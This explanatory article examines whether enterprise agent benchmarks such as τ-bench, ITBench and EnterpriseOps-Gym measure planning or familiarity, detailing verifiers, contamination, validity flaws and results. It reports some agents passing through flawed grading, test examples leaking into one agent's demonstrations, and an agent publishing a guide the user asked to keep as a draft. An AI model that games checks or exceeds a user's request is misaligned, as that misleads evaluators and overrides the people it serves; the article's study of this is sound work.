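# Enterprise agent benchmarks: do they measure planning ability or familiarity with the task?

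## What an enterprise agent benchmark is, and what counts as planning

An enterprise agent benchmark is a set of office tasks in a copy or imitation of a company's computer systems. Researchers run AI agents on the tasks and score what the agents get done. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action through a tool, reading the result, and choosing again until it stops. The tasks come from departments such as customer service, sales, personnel and IT. Benchmark makers usually describe them as tests of reasoning and planning. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance all rest on the scores.

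Critics doubt both uses. A high score might come from planning, but it might also come from lenient grading, or from having seen the answers or many similar tasks. The terms needed to tell these causes apart are easiest to explain with a small invented example.

### A support ticket

Suppose a customer of an office equipment company opens a ticket asking for a refund on a docking station, and an agent receives the instruction "Resolve ticket 4471." Company rules let staff refund an item to the customer's card within 30 days of delivery; after that, they may only give store credit. Either way, they must write the reason on the ticket before closing it, because closed tickets can't be edited. The ticket gives the customer's name but not the delivery date.

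A competent agent reads the ticket, searches the orders for the name, opens the right order (delivered 41 days ago), issues a store credit of $120, writes its reason on the ticket and closes it. This takes six turns of the loop, and at each turn the model's input is only the instruction, the rule and what its tools have returned so far.

The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Any model would fail this ticket in a harness that stops after five turns, so a score always reflects the model and harness together. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) ran all twelve of its models in one harness, OpenHands, which at least rules out different harnesses as the reason their scores differ.

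A scenario is one problem together with the environment in which it occurs and the outcome that counts as success. Here that means the ticket, the company's database as it stood at the start, and the credit, note and closed status that the database should contain at the end. A verifier is the program or check that decides whether the agent achieved that outcome. It might check that the customer has one store credit of $120 and no card refund, and that the ticket has a note and a status of "closed". A careful verifier would also confirm that nobody else's order has changed. The agent's own claim that it succeeded isn't enough. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

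Language models answer with some randomness, so the same agent may solve the ticket on one attempt and wrongly refund the card on the next. Researchers therefore often run each scenario several times. If c of n attempts succeed, the scenario's success rate is c/n. The average of these rates over all scenarios is pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed when the agent gets one try per scenario. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all of k attempts at a scenario succeed. The paper estimates it for each scenario by dividing the number of ways to pick k of the c successes by the number of ways to pick k of the n attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds on all of three attempts only about 42% of the time, which matters to a shop with many customers.

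### Why office work looks like a test of planning

Planning means choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal, taking into account their effects and the rules that apply, and revising them when something unexpected happens. The ticket requires a little of each. The agent has to see that the rule excludes a card refund, and it has to write the note before it closes the ticket. If the search returns two customers with the same name, it has to stop and find out which one is asking.

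Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnterpriseOps-Gym* that enterprise agents change live databases that other people and programs use, often irreversibly, so the effects of an early mistake spread. In one of their examples, an agent must attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" for any article that an automated search has found. The request doesn't include the customer's email address, so the agent must find the contact listed on the case and then look up that contact's user record. The agent chose the wrong label and never found the address.

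Later steps also depend on earlier ones, sometimes in long chains. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) connected agents to almost 17,000 tools for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. To create a virtual machine there, an agent must first create the disks, network interfaces and other resources the machine relies on.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) treats each task as a partially observable Markov decision process. This process has a state (the whole database, say), a set of actions, a transition function that takes a state and an action to the next state, and a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The agent never sees the state and must act on observations, which are the replies to its own queries.

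*WorkWorlds* (2026) compares the same eight tasks in a full simulated company and in a smaller environment built around each task. In the full company, agents failed 175 graded criteria because they never reached the evidence, compared with 63 in the smaller environments, even though they read files and records nearly twice as often (28.6 times per run compared with 15.2). Deciding where to look and when to stop is a modest form of planning, and an environment that contains only the relevant files removes most of the need for it.

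A task can take place in an office system without making much use of these features. *WorkArena* (2024) has agents filter lists, fill in forms and order items from a catalogue on ServiceNow, a platform for handling internal company requests. Its successor, *WorkArena++* (2024), describes those tasks as tests of basic interaction with the interface that require no complex problem-solving. Part of CRMArena-Pro is similar. One of its tasks asks which employee should take a new support case, and the single-turn version of the query gives the procedure, so the agent only has to carry it out: look for the most experience with the issue, then with the product, then the lightest workload. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Huang and colleagues tested in 2025, passed more than 80% of the tasks of this kind and a much smaller share of the others.

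A verifier that inspects the final database doesn't measure planning directly. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, groups τ-bench with environments that test planning only implicitly, through task completion, and separates them from benchmarks that ask directly for valid sequences of actions. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tests the plans themselves in 22 fields, under conditions that include broken tools, unnecessary tools and unsolvable tasks. It argues that end-to-end benchmarks can't diagnose planning in this way. Inferring planning ability from an end-to-end score is valid only if the agent couldn't have succeeded without planning.

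### Three kinds of familiarity

An agent's success reflects familiarity when it comes from earlier exposure to the answer, the type of task or the environment, rather than from working the problem out. Each kind of exposure needs a separate test.

An agent is familiar with the answer if ticket 4471 and its solution were in the model's training data, or in material the agent can reach during the test. This is usually called contamination, and it can happen through the harness as well as the model. In December 2025 Princeton HAL dropped one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's file of worked demonstrations contained examples from the test. The natural check is a held-out task, which is kept private so that neither models nor developers have had access to it. If the new ticket matches the old one except that delivery was 12 days ago, an agent that works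 the problem out refunds the card, while one that relies on memory issues a store credit. Crediting exactly $120 without opening the order would be equally strong evidence of memorization.

Familiarity with the type of task is harder to detect, because an agent may have practised on thousands of similar tickets without having seen the one in the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes how one model can rank above another because it has had more exposure to the test task, rather than because it is better. The paper builds on a remedy called "train-before-test", which trains every model on the type of task before testing it. If the gap between two models then closes, unequal practice probably caused it.

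Another approach is to vary the pattern of the tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates tasks that cover a broader range of tool use than τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and reports that models with near-perfect scores on τ²-bench do worse on the new tasks. Scores would drop in this way if the models relied on familiarity with the original tasks. But the method is also designed to produce difficult tasks, and harder tasks lower a good planner's score too.

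An agent can be familiar with the environment, meaning it has learned from exposure to the software where the buttons are, what a tool expects, and which error messages it can ignore. One can test for this by keeping the goal the same and changing the environment so that the old routine fails. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) does this for command-line agents, for instance by installing a version of a tool with a different interface from the one the agent would assume. It also rates how plausible each change is, because an absurd obstacle would prove little.

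*StressWeb* (2026) disturbs websites in several ways. Agents passed 46.1% of checkpoints when actions failed and 43.0% when pop-ups got in the way, but only 31.3% and 26.2% in two settings that changed the rules of interaction. *StressWeb* infers that agents rely more on learned habits than on what the page shows them. That seems right, though a human clerk would also slow down if the buttons worked differently. An agent that is planning, rather than following habit, notices the problem and recovers, so what it does after the first failed step is more informative than the pass rate.

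An assistant that already knows an employer's ticketing system is useful. But if it does well because of that familiarity, its performance is weak evidence of how it would handle a different system or a new kind of ticket.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and covers language-model benchmarks of all kinds, so it is only indirect evidence about enterprise benchmarks.

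One part of construct validity is content validity, or how well a benchmark covers the work it is meant to represent. A benchmark made up of refund tickets is poor evidence of how well an agent handles payroll. Xu and colleagues started from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations when choosing their tasks, but they still caution against concluding from the results that any whole job can be automated.

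Agreement with outside measures is another part. Scores should rise and fall with other measures of the same ability and be largely independent of measures of unrelated abilities. They should also predict later outcomes, and for an enterprise agent the obvious one is performance after a company deploys it.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions for agent benchmarks. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the grade is positive if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. If either condition fails, readers can't reliably infer the agent's ability from its grade.

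τ-bench supplies examples of both breaks. Some of its airline requests are impossible under the rules, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final database is then the unchanged one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent which returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. That is a failure of task validity, and a success that owes nothing to planning or to familiarity. As for outcome validity, Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn full marks after processing a return without the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. The error can run the other way, too: Anthropic describes a τ²-bench flight problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better, and failed.

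Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Caban argues that such flaws compound from task design through simulated users to grading. By Caban's formula, a benchmark that preserves 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal at the three stages ends up with 42%. Caban acknowledges that the formula is a heuristic, and could not put a number on the grading stage for any of the benchmarks examined.

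### The earlier benchmarks

Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 show what the field had to work with. The counts are their makers' own.

| Benchmark | Year | Domain | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 2024 | Internal requests and records on ServiceNow | 33 tasks, 19,912 instances |
| τ-bench | 2024 | Customer service for a shop and an airline | 165 (115 retail, 50 airline) |
| TheAgentCompany | 2024 | A simulated software company | 175 |
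| CRMArena-Pro | 2025 | Sales, service and price quotes on Salesforce | 4,280 queries |

At first, the best agents completed 30% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany and about 58% in the easier, single-turn form of CRMArena-Pro. Those figures are now out of date. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. τ³-bench includes tests of voice conversation and of work with internal company documents.

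The large query counts in the table can overstate how many kinds of work a benchmark covers. Malay and colleagues list CRMArena-Pro with 8,560 tasks from 19 templates. Huang and colleagues count 100 queries for each of 19 tasks in each of two simulated companies, plus 480 about confidentiality, which makes 4,280. The higher figure is exactly double, probably because it counts every query once as a single request and once as a conversation. Either way, there are only 19 templates. The hundred versions of the case-routing question differ in names and numbers, so an agent that knows the procedure for one knows it for most of the others. Adding queries gives a more precise measure of performance on those 19 kinds of work but adds little coverage, and a short list of templates is also easier to practise for.

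There are three views of the scores, and more than one can be partly right. EnterpriseOps-Gym and ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations, security compliance and cloud spending, present their tasks as tests of reasoning and planning. If they are, scores should hold up on held-out tasks and in altered environments. Sceptics hold that the benchmarks largely reward familiarity, in which case scores should fall when the answer, the pattern or the software is new, and fall further than added difficulty would explain. The third view treats usefulness at work as a separate quantity, because an agent might plan well on tasks that had not leaked and still cost its employer more in checking and repair than it saves.

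## How ITBench tests operations, security and cloud-cost work

IBM and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign released ITBench in February 2025 to test agents on the work of a company's IT department. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora et al., 2025) describes 94 scenarios from three kinds of job. In the 42 SRE (site reliability engineering) scenarios, the agent must find a fault in a live service and get the service working again. In the 50 CISO (chief information security officer) scenarios, it must check whether a system complies with a security rule. The two FinOps (financial operations) scenarios begin with a cloud bill that has gone over budget.

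Jha and colleagues ran the scenarios with several language models to see what difference the models' reasoning and planning made. How well the scores measure this depends on which decisions the agent had to make and which its designers had already made through the prompts, tools and order of work.

### The parts of a scenario

ITBench defines a scenario as an ordered list of four parts, (M, E, T, D). M is the metadata, which includes a name, a description, a difficulty level and the ground truth (the correct answer that the verifier uses). E is the environment, a working computer system with the problem in it. T is the set of triggering events, usually alerts from monitoring software. D is the desired outcome, which for an outage is that the alerts in T have cleared.

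The alert does not always point to the fault. For example, if the cache fails in a web shop's recommendation service, the alert may report a high error rate in the advertising service. The agent starts from the alert, and only the verifier has the ground truth.

Most of the environments run on Kubernetes, software that manages applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Engineers package each program and the files it needs in a container, and Kubernetes runs the containers in small units called pods. Engineers specify the state they want, such as three copies of the checkout program with a certain amount of memory each, and Kubernetes starts and stops pods until the cluster matches. The settings for one program are called its deployment, and each running copy is a replica. Engineers read and change the settings with a command-line tool called kubectl.

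A typical ITBench cluster runs Astronomy Shop, a demonstration web shop from the OpenTelemetry project. The shop consists of many small services, such as checkout, email and advertising, that call one another over the network. A fault in one service can therefore cause errors in another several calls away. The cluster also runs monitoring tools. Prometheus stores metrics, such as processor load over time. Loki stores logs, the messages that programs write as they run. Jaeger stores traces, each of which records one customer request's path through the services. Grafana displays all this data and raises the alerts.

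For each scenario, a program called the benchmark runner builds a new environment and injects a fault, such as a network rule that blocks all traffic to port 8080 of a chosen service. The runner then confirms that the shop is running and the right alerts have fired before it gives the agent the cluster's address and credentials. When the agent signals that it has finished, the verifier compares the result with the ground truth, and the runner deletes the environment. Each scenario gets a new environment partly because the agent can seriously damage the one it works in.

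The 42 SRE scenarios contain 21 fault patterns, which Jha and colleagues derived from a review of 105 incidents in IBM's online services. Each pattern appears twice, once with traces available to the agent and once without. The framework can produce many more variants. For example, it can apply the fault that kills a pod to any of the 18 pods in a hotel-booking application that it also supports.

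### The decision process

Like CRMArena-Pro, ITBench treats the agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state sₜ is a snapshot of the whole environment at step t, and an observation oₜ = h(sₜ) might be the list of active alerts or the last hundred lines of a log. The agent's action aₜ takes the environment to sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ). One action is to stop, and the agent succeeds if the environment is then in the goal state.

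In such a process, some actions repair the system, while others only help the agent work out which state the system is in. Much of the planning is choosing between them, because a repair made too early may be the wrong one, and each further query takes time while customers see errors.

The formalism fits repairs better than diagnoses. A diagnosis ends in a written report and may leave the cluster's state unchanged. The formula for g also makes the next state depend only on the last state and the agent's action, but a live system fluctuates on its own. Jha and colleagues mention processor use of 58% in one run of a scenario and 71% in another.

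### From alert to repair

ITBench's baseline agent for SRE work has two parts. A diagnosis agent investigates and writes a report, then a mitigation agent reads the report and tries to clear the alert. (Mitigation means stopping the harm, whether or not its cause has been removed.) The harness fixes this order, but the diagnosis agent decides what to examine and when to stop investigating.

Both use tools that are language-model prompts. When the agent asks to see all pods in the default group, a tool called NL2Kubectl turns the request into the command "kubectl get pods -n default" and runs it. Similar tools fetch alerts, metrics, logs and traces. If a command is malformed, an automatic checker returns the error and the model tries again. Another step condenses long logs and traces, because the raw data from one incident would exceed any model's input limit. The agent's prompt also contains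 worked examples of tool use.

In scenario 15, the injected fault corrupts requests that one service sends to another. The alerts show high error rates in the checkout and email services. An agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, fetched the alerts and looked at the deployment settings. It found that the email service had only one replica, concluded that the service was short of resources, and added a second replica, after which the alerts cleared.

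The verifier grades diagnosis and mitigation separately. Mitigation passes if the alerts have cleared, so this run passed that part. Diagnosis passes if the component the report names as the root cause exactly matches the ground truth. ITBench had no automatic way to grade the agent's explanation of what was wrong with the component, so a report could name the right service for the wrong reason and still pass. In scenario 15, the agent blamed a memory limit when nothing was wrong with the memory.

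Adding replicas and restarting services are standard fixes, so an agent that tries them on every alert will sometimes clear one without understanding the problem. Jha and colleagues point out that human engineers also fix incidents whose cause they never find. Such a repair is still useful, but it is weak evidence that the agent diagnosed the problem.

Agents can also find the cause of a fault without repairing it. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the SRE tests, usually found the cause in scenario 13, which is labelled easy, but no agent ever repaired it. In scenario 19, GPT-4o failed partly because it misused the harness's own tools. It sent arguments to the trace tool in the wrong format and got an error. After many more attempts, it ended with two repair plans in plain text while the alert was still active.

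### Partial credit and difficulty

An all-or-nothing grade treats a diagnosis that was one service off like a wild guess. ITBench therefore adds a partial score from 0 to 1, the normalized topology-aware match (NTAM). It requires a map of the system on which the nodes are components and the links are connections between them, such as a deployment and the pods it controls. Several things determine the score:

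- A named component earns more the closer it is to the true one on the map, and the type of link between them also counts.
- Components with few connections earn more than heavily connected ones, because naming them narrows the search further. Search engines use a similar idea when they give rare words more weight than common ones.
- When the verifier grades the whole chain of components through which the fault spread, the root cause counts for more than the other links.
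- Naming too many or too few components lowers the score.

Jha and colleagues describe these parts in words rather than as a single equation, and users can adjust the weight of each. An NTAM of 0.4 therefore doesn't translate into something concrete like "two links away", but it is useful for comparing agents under the same settings.

GPT-4o's root-cause score averaged 0.39, although it named exactly the right cause in only 13.8% of runs. If every exact answer scored 1, its other runs averaged about 0.29, compared with about 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's wrong answers were therefore closer to the fault on average, but an agent can get close without much investigation. In 18 of the 21 fault patterns, the fault spreads over a chain of four links or fewer, so an agent that simply blamed the service named in the alert would often earn some credit.

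ITBench also records how long diagnoses and repairs take, but these times are hard to compare between models because each average covers only successful runs. Llama 3.1 8B had the quickest successful diagnoses, averaging 58 seconds compared with 72 for GPT-4o, but only about 1% of its diagnoses were correct.

Each SRE scenario has a complexity value, which is the geometric mean of three numbers:

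complexity = ∛(length of the fault's path × number of repair steps × number of technologies)

In one scenario, a deployment uses the wrong program image. It has a path of length 2, one repair step and one technology, so its complexity is ∛(2 × 1 × 1), or about 1.3. Another scenario, a memory leak, has a path of length 8, six repair steps and three technologies, so its complexity is ∛(8 × 6 × 3), or about 5.2. Doubling any of the three numbers raises the complexity by 26%.

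Jha and colleagues left the number of queries needed to find the fault out of the formula because that number depends on the monitoring tools and the searcher's expertise. The formula therefore describes the incident rather than the search for its cause. But any long-range planning the SRE scenarios demand must come mostly from that search, because most of the repairs are short. Ten of the 21 patterns need one repair step and seven need two. The search can be long; the conference slides for *ITBench* mention a GPT-4o run of 93 turns.

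### From security rule to checking code

The CISO scenarios use rules from the Center for Internet Security, which calls its lists of recommended settings "benchmarks". One of the rules for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, an operating system for servers, concerns cron, a program that runs commands on a schedule. A file called cron.allow must exist and list the people who may use cron, and it must not include two unauthorized users, user1 and user2. Another file, cron.deny, must not exist.

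A company may want to check the two files on thousands of servers every day, which is impractical by hand, so the agent has to write code that does the checking. It writes a playbook for Ansible, a tool that carries out instructions on remote machines, to collect the relevant settings from the server. It also writes a policy in Rego, a language for writing rules. A program called Open Policy Agent applies the policy to the collected settings and returns pass or fail.

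The verifier grades the work by running the agent's playbook on a real server, applying the agent's policy to the output and comparing the result with the correct verdict. The benchmark introduces misconfigurations at random, so the correct verdict is sometimes "fail".

An agent built on Llama 3.1 405B solved the cron scenario but failed on a similar rule, which gives users at most one minute to complete a remote login. Its playbook worked, but its Rego policy contained a syntax error. The agent kept revising and rerunning the policy until it reached the retry limit, but the version it left for grading was still invalid.

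The instructions for both scenarios list the main steps in order. The agent must first collect the configuration (Ansible is suggested) and then check it with Rego. The instructions also name the two files it must create and require it to fix and rerun faulty code. The agent has little left to plan except how to respond to error messages. The hard part is writing correct code in two specialized languages, and a model trained on plenty of Rego has an advantage that has little to do with planning.

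Twenty of the 50 CISO scenarios take this form. In ten more, the agent must produce the same pair of files for a Kubernetes cluster, with kubectl commands in place of the Ansible playbook. In another ten, it writes a single policy for Kyverno, a rule checker built for Kubernetes. In the last ten, it revises an existing Kyverno policy to match a changed rule. ITBench labels the new Kyverno policies easy, the revisions hard and the other 30 scenarios medium.

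### From cost alert to diagnosis

Cloud providers charge for the machines a cluster uses, and a program called OpenCost divides that charge among the deployments. In both FinOps scenarios, OpenCost reports that an application is over budget, by 20% in the worked examples.

The harder scenario involves an autoscaler, which adds replicas when demand rises and removes them when it falls. Its threshold is too low, so it adds replicas the shop doesn't need. To diagnose this, the agent has to notice that there are more replicas than usual, check whether demand explains them, find that the replicas are mostly idle, and then read the autoscaler's settings. The fix is to correct the threshold and delete the surplus replicas.

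In the easier scenario, demand has grown and the autoscaler has correctly added replicas. The only problem is a budget alert that is set too low, so the agent should raise the alert's threshold and leave the replicas alone.

Both cases start with a similar alert and an unusually large number of replicas, but they need opposite responses, depending on how busy the replicas are. In a sample run that Jha and colleagues describe, the agent saw that the advertising service had many replicas and recommended cutting them without checking how busy they were. The shop was under heavy load, so the cut would have slowed it down. This is a planning failure in the ordinary sense, because one more query would have ruled out the wrong explanation.

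The verifier checks whether the agent found the cause and whether it fixed the problem. It also measures how close the final costs and efficiency are to the best achievable values:

proximity = 1 − |observed − optimal| / optimal

If the best achievable cost is $1.00 an hour and the agent leaves the application at $1.50, its proximity is 0.5. It would also get 0.5 for cutting the cost to $0.50, which would probably leave the shop with too little computing power. The formula doesn't distinguish overspending from excessive cuts. It also didn't separate the models in practice, since all four scored between 0.47 and 0.49 for processor cost, including two that never diagnosed anything.

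### The results of February 2025

Jha and colleagues ran GPT-4o, two Llama models and IBM's own Granite 3.1 8B ten times on each SRE scenario. GPT-4o's success rate was 13.8% for diagnosis and 11.4% for mitigation. No other model reached 4% on either measure.

| SRE scenarios | Runs | Diagnosed | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 420 | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Easy | 100 | 36.0% | 21.0% |
| Medium | 220 | 7.7% | 12.3% |
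| Hard | 100 | 5.0% | 0% |
| With traces | 210 | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| Without traces | 210 | 9.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o's diagnosis rate fell from 18.1% with traces to 9.5% without them, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives the rate with traces as 13.8%, which is actually the average of the two. Successful mitigations fell much more steeply, from 42 runs to six. Jha and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of real applications have tracing switched on, so the results without traces are more relevant to most applications.

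GPT-4o did worse as complexity increased. The harder scenarios may need more planning, but they also demand wider knowledge, because complexity is calculated partly from the number of technologies involved. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed to the decline.

On the medium scenarios, GPT-4o cleared the alerts in 27 runs but found the cause in only 17, so at least ten of the repairs came without a correct diagnosis. Scenario 15 was not an isolated case, and mitigation scores are a limited measure of root cause analysis.

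Repeated runs of the same scenario often ended differently, even though the model settings were chosen to keep its output as constant as possible. GPT-4o repaired scenario 16 in six of ten runs and scenario 21 in five. By the pass^k estimate that τ-bench uses, an agent that succeeds in six of ten runs has only about a 17% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The paper attributes the variation to small changes in the live monitoring data, which alter the model's input and then its choices. (For scenario 13 it gives two different diagnosis rates, six in ten in the main text and about eight in ten in the appendix.)

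GPT-4o-mini had the best overall result in the CISO scenarios, at 25.2%. GPT-4o, a larger and more expensive model, effectively tied with it at 24.7%, since each figure has a standard error of almost three points. The two models were strong on different tasks. GPT-4o passed 40.3% of the runs that asked for a new Kyverno policy, compared with 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini. On the Red Hat servers, GPT-4o-mini passed 30.4% of runs and GPT-4o only 7.6%.

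Skill with particular languages and file formats seems a likelier explanation for that pattern than general planning ability, although Jha and colleagues didn't test this. The difficulty labels don't predict the scores well. GPT-4o did better on the hard revisions (17.7%) than on the medium Red Hat scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini did better on both medium groups than on the easy one.

On the two FinOps scenarios, GPT-4o found the cause in 33% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in about 17%. No model fixed either problem, which is why the paper's summary reports 0%. Two scenarios are too few to show much about cost work in general.

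All these numbers are now out of date. By May 2026, the best model scored 47% on *ITBench-AA* (2026), a successor from Artificial Analysis and IBM that tests SRE diagnosis on stored incident data and uses different scoring.

### The conference version

In July 2025 Jha and colleagues presented a revised ITBench with 102 scenarios at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the SRE scenarios, 25.2% of the CISO scenarios and 25.8% of the FinOps scenarios. The FinOps figure excludes scenarios about detecting unusual costs, for which they reported an F1 score of 0.35.

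| Version | Scenarios | SRE | CISO | FinOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 94 | 13.8% | 25.2% | 0% |
| July 2025 | 102 | 11.4% | 25.2% | 25.8%, and F1 of 0.35 for anomalies |

The two summaries alone do not show that agents became slightly worse at SRE work or much better at controlling costs.

The SRE figure appears to have changed because the headline switched to a different measure. The February figure was GPT-4o's diagnosis rate, 13.8%. The model's mitigation rate in the same experiments was 11.4%, which is exactly the July figure, and the conference slides for *ITBench* label that figure "Failure Mitigation". Mitigation is closer to what "resolve" normally means, but an agent can pass that measure without knowing what went wrong.

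The slides still list 42 SRE and 50 CISO scenarios, which leaves ten for FinOps, up from two. *Agentic Solutions for IT Financial Operations*, an IBM paper (Turkkan, Murali and colleagues, 2026), describes six ITBench scenarios of a new kind, each a question about a table of cloud bills. Easy questions require simple retrieval and totals, medium ones require extracting values from structured fields, and difficult ones require several nested database queries. An answer passes if it matches the ground truth. The other four scenarios probably include the two original cost alerts and the anomaly detection. The rise from 0% to 25.8% is therefore weak evidence of progress, because answering a question from a billing table is a different task from repairing a misconfigured autoscaler.

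F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of the agent's alarms that were real anomalies, and recall is the share of the real anomalies that it caught. An agent with 27% precision and 50% recall would score 0.35.

### What "multi-domain" means here

ITBench tests all three domains with the same scenario format, runner and step-by-step loop. The three baseline agents all alternate between reasoning and acting, but each has its own prompts, tools and worked examples, written for one kind of job.

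| | SRE | CISO | FinOps (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 42 | 50 | 2 |
| Main tools | Queries for alerts, metrics, logs and traces; kubectl commands | Tools that write and run Kyverno, Rego and Ansible code | Largely the SRE tools, plus cost data |
| What the agent delivers | A report and a repair | Code that checks a rule | A cause and a cheaper configuration |
| Main check | Right component named; alerts cleared | Right pass-or-fail verdict | Right cause; problem fixed |
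| Best model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini, tied with GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

The three scores therefore describe three specialist agents, some of which used the same underlying model, rather than one general agent working across departments. The February figures also don't show that GPT-4o was twice as good at security as at operations. The CISO agent received a plan in its instructions, while the SRE agent had to work out for itself how to investigate the monitoring data, so the gap reflects the help each agent had as well as the difficulty of the work.

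Turkkan and colleagues' work on the six billing questions shows how much the specialist tools matter. Their first agent used a general loop and a simple tool for writing database queries, and it often chose the wrong columns or made up results. They rewrote the prompts to address mistakes found in runs by Llama 3.3 70B, but this helped only the Llama models. A better query tool then helped every model. Finally, they told the agent to split each question into simple queries and leave the harder calculations to a Python tool, and accuracy rose to as much as 90%. All four versions were tested with the same models, including GPT-4o. Someone who saw only the last score might credit the model with working out how to break down the problems, when the engineers had written that method into its harness.

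The public leaderboards follow the same division. Submitters register each agent as an SRE, CISO or FinOps agent and receive matching scenarios. The project page for IBM's *ITBench* (2025) links to separate rankings for SRE and CISO work but none for FinOps. IBM's two released baseline agents are also separate programs.

Building separate agents is reasonable for a company that may well want a specialist for each department, but it limits what we can learn from the benchmark about planning in general. A stronger test would run one agent, with the same prompts and tools, on all three groups of scenarios. The framework would allow that, but the published 2025 results don't include it.

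Another test would be a scenario that crosses departments, like one of the real incidents that Jha and colleagues studied. Staff who were shrinking a database cluster to save money deleted healthy machines by mistake, which caused high error rates in seven services. They took an hour to notice the problem, another hour to diagnose it and two more to fix it. An agent handling the whole incident would have to weigh the savings against the risk of an outage, but ITBench assigns each scenario to a single domain.

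## The case that these benchmarks test planning

ITBench gave its security agents most of their plan in the instructions, whereas EnterpriseOps-Gym was designed to remove every difficulty except planning. ServiceNow Research and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, released the benchmark in March 2026, and it is the fullest statement of the view that enterprise benchmarks test planning. Malay and colleagues assume that the agent has already been given the right tools and the relevant knowledge. If it still fails, they argue, the most likely cause is a bad plan.

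### The design

The benchmark has 1,150 tasks in eight domains: customer service, IT service management (ITSM), human resources, email, calendars, file storage, team chat, and "hybrid" tasks, which usually combine two of the other domains. ITSM covers incidents, faults and changes to equipment. The tasks use 164 database tables and 512 tools that read or change records.

The tables refer to one another. A support case, for instance, holds the IDs of a customer, a product and a group of staff, each recorded in another table. An average task involves about 25 tables and 3,443 rows, so an agent often has to look up several records before it can create or change one. The annotators who wrote the tasks needed about nine steps on average to solve one, and 34 for the longest.

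The annotators also wrote the verifiers, which are queries that inspect the database after the agent stops. Each task has 5.3 checks on average and at most 44, and the agent must pass them all. They test whether the agent reached the goal, the records still refer to one another correctly, and the agent followed company policy. The agent can take any route to the right final state.

On their project page, Malay and colleagues explain why this should require planning "rather than greedy tool calls". A greedy agent takes whichever action looks best at the moment. Because every action permanently changes the database, a greedy choice can make the goal unreachable. In the invented ticket 4471, a greedy agent might close the ticket as soon as the store credit went through and then be unable to add the required note.

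In the standard setting, the agent gets only the tools its task needs from the full set of 512. In the examples that Malay and colleagues print, that means 4 to 14 tools. Every model runs in the same simple loop of reasoning and acting.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best in March 2026, with a pass@1 of 37.4%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, reached 24.5%. The later conference abstract lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the leader with 34.1%, the plain average of its eight domain scores. The March table gives Sonnet 30.9%, apparently because it weights domains by their number of tasks. Newer models do better. By December, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, an independent version, was 51.1%.

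### Three failures

The paper's main example is the support case described earlier, in which the agent mislabelled a help article and never found the customer's email address. To find the address, the agent had to reason backwards from the email to the contact named on the case, and the request didn't mention those steps. Failing to work them out is a planning failure by almost any definition.

The diagnosis is less clear for the label. The expected answer is "suggested", but the customer service policy in the paper's appendix also has "resolution" for articles that prove useful in resolving the case and "applied" for everything else. An article that the agent found by searching and then used in its solution seems to fit both "suggested" and "resolution". An agent could plan every step correctly and still fail the task by choosing "resolution".

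An ITSM example is better evidence for the makers' view. An employee who had fixed a network failure asked the agent to draft a guide and link it to incident INC0000004. Two companies in the database had an incident with that number, and the search tool returned the wrong company's. The agent could have noticed the error from the record alone, which had the wrong description, the wrong person in charge and a status of "new", although the employee's incident was resolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked the guide to it anyway. It also published the guide, because that was the tool's default, although the employee had asked for a draft.

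In another customer service task, the model found a retired help article, republished it, created a missing staff group, added the right employee and assigned her the case. But it left the case's status at "new", when a case must be marked "pending" once an article is linked to it. The model passed four of five checks and failed the task. Malay and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow an action through to its consequences. The model may also have had a sound plan and overlooked a step that a checklist would catch.

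### Longer tasks, more thinking, more tools

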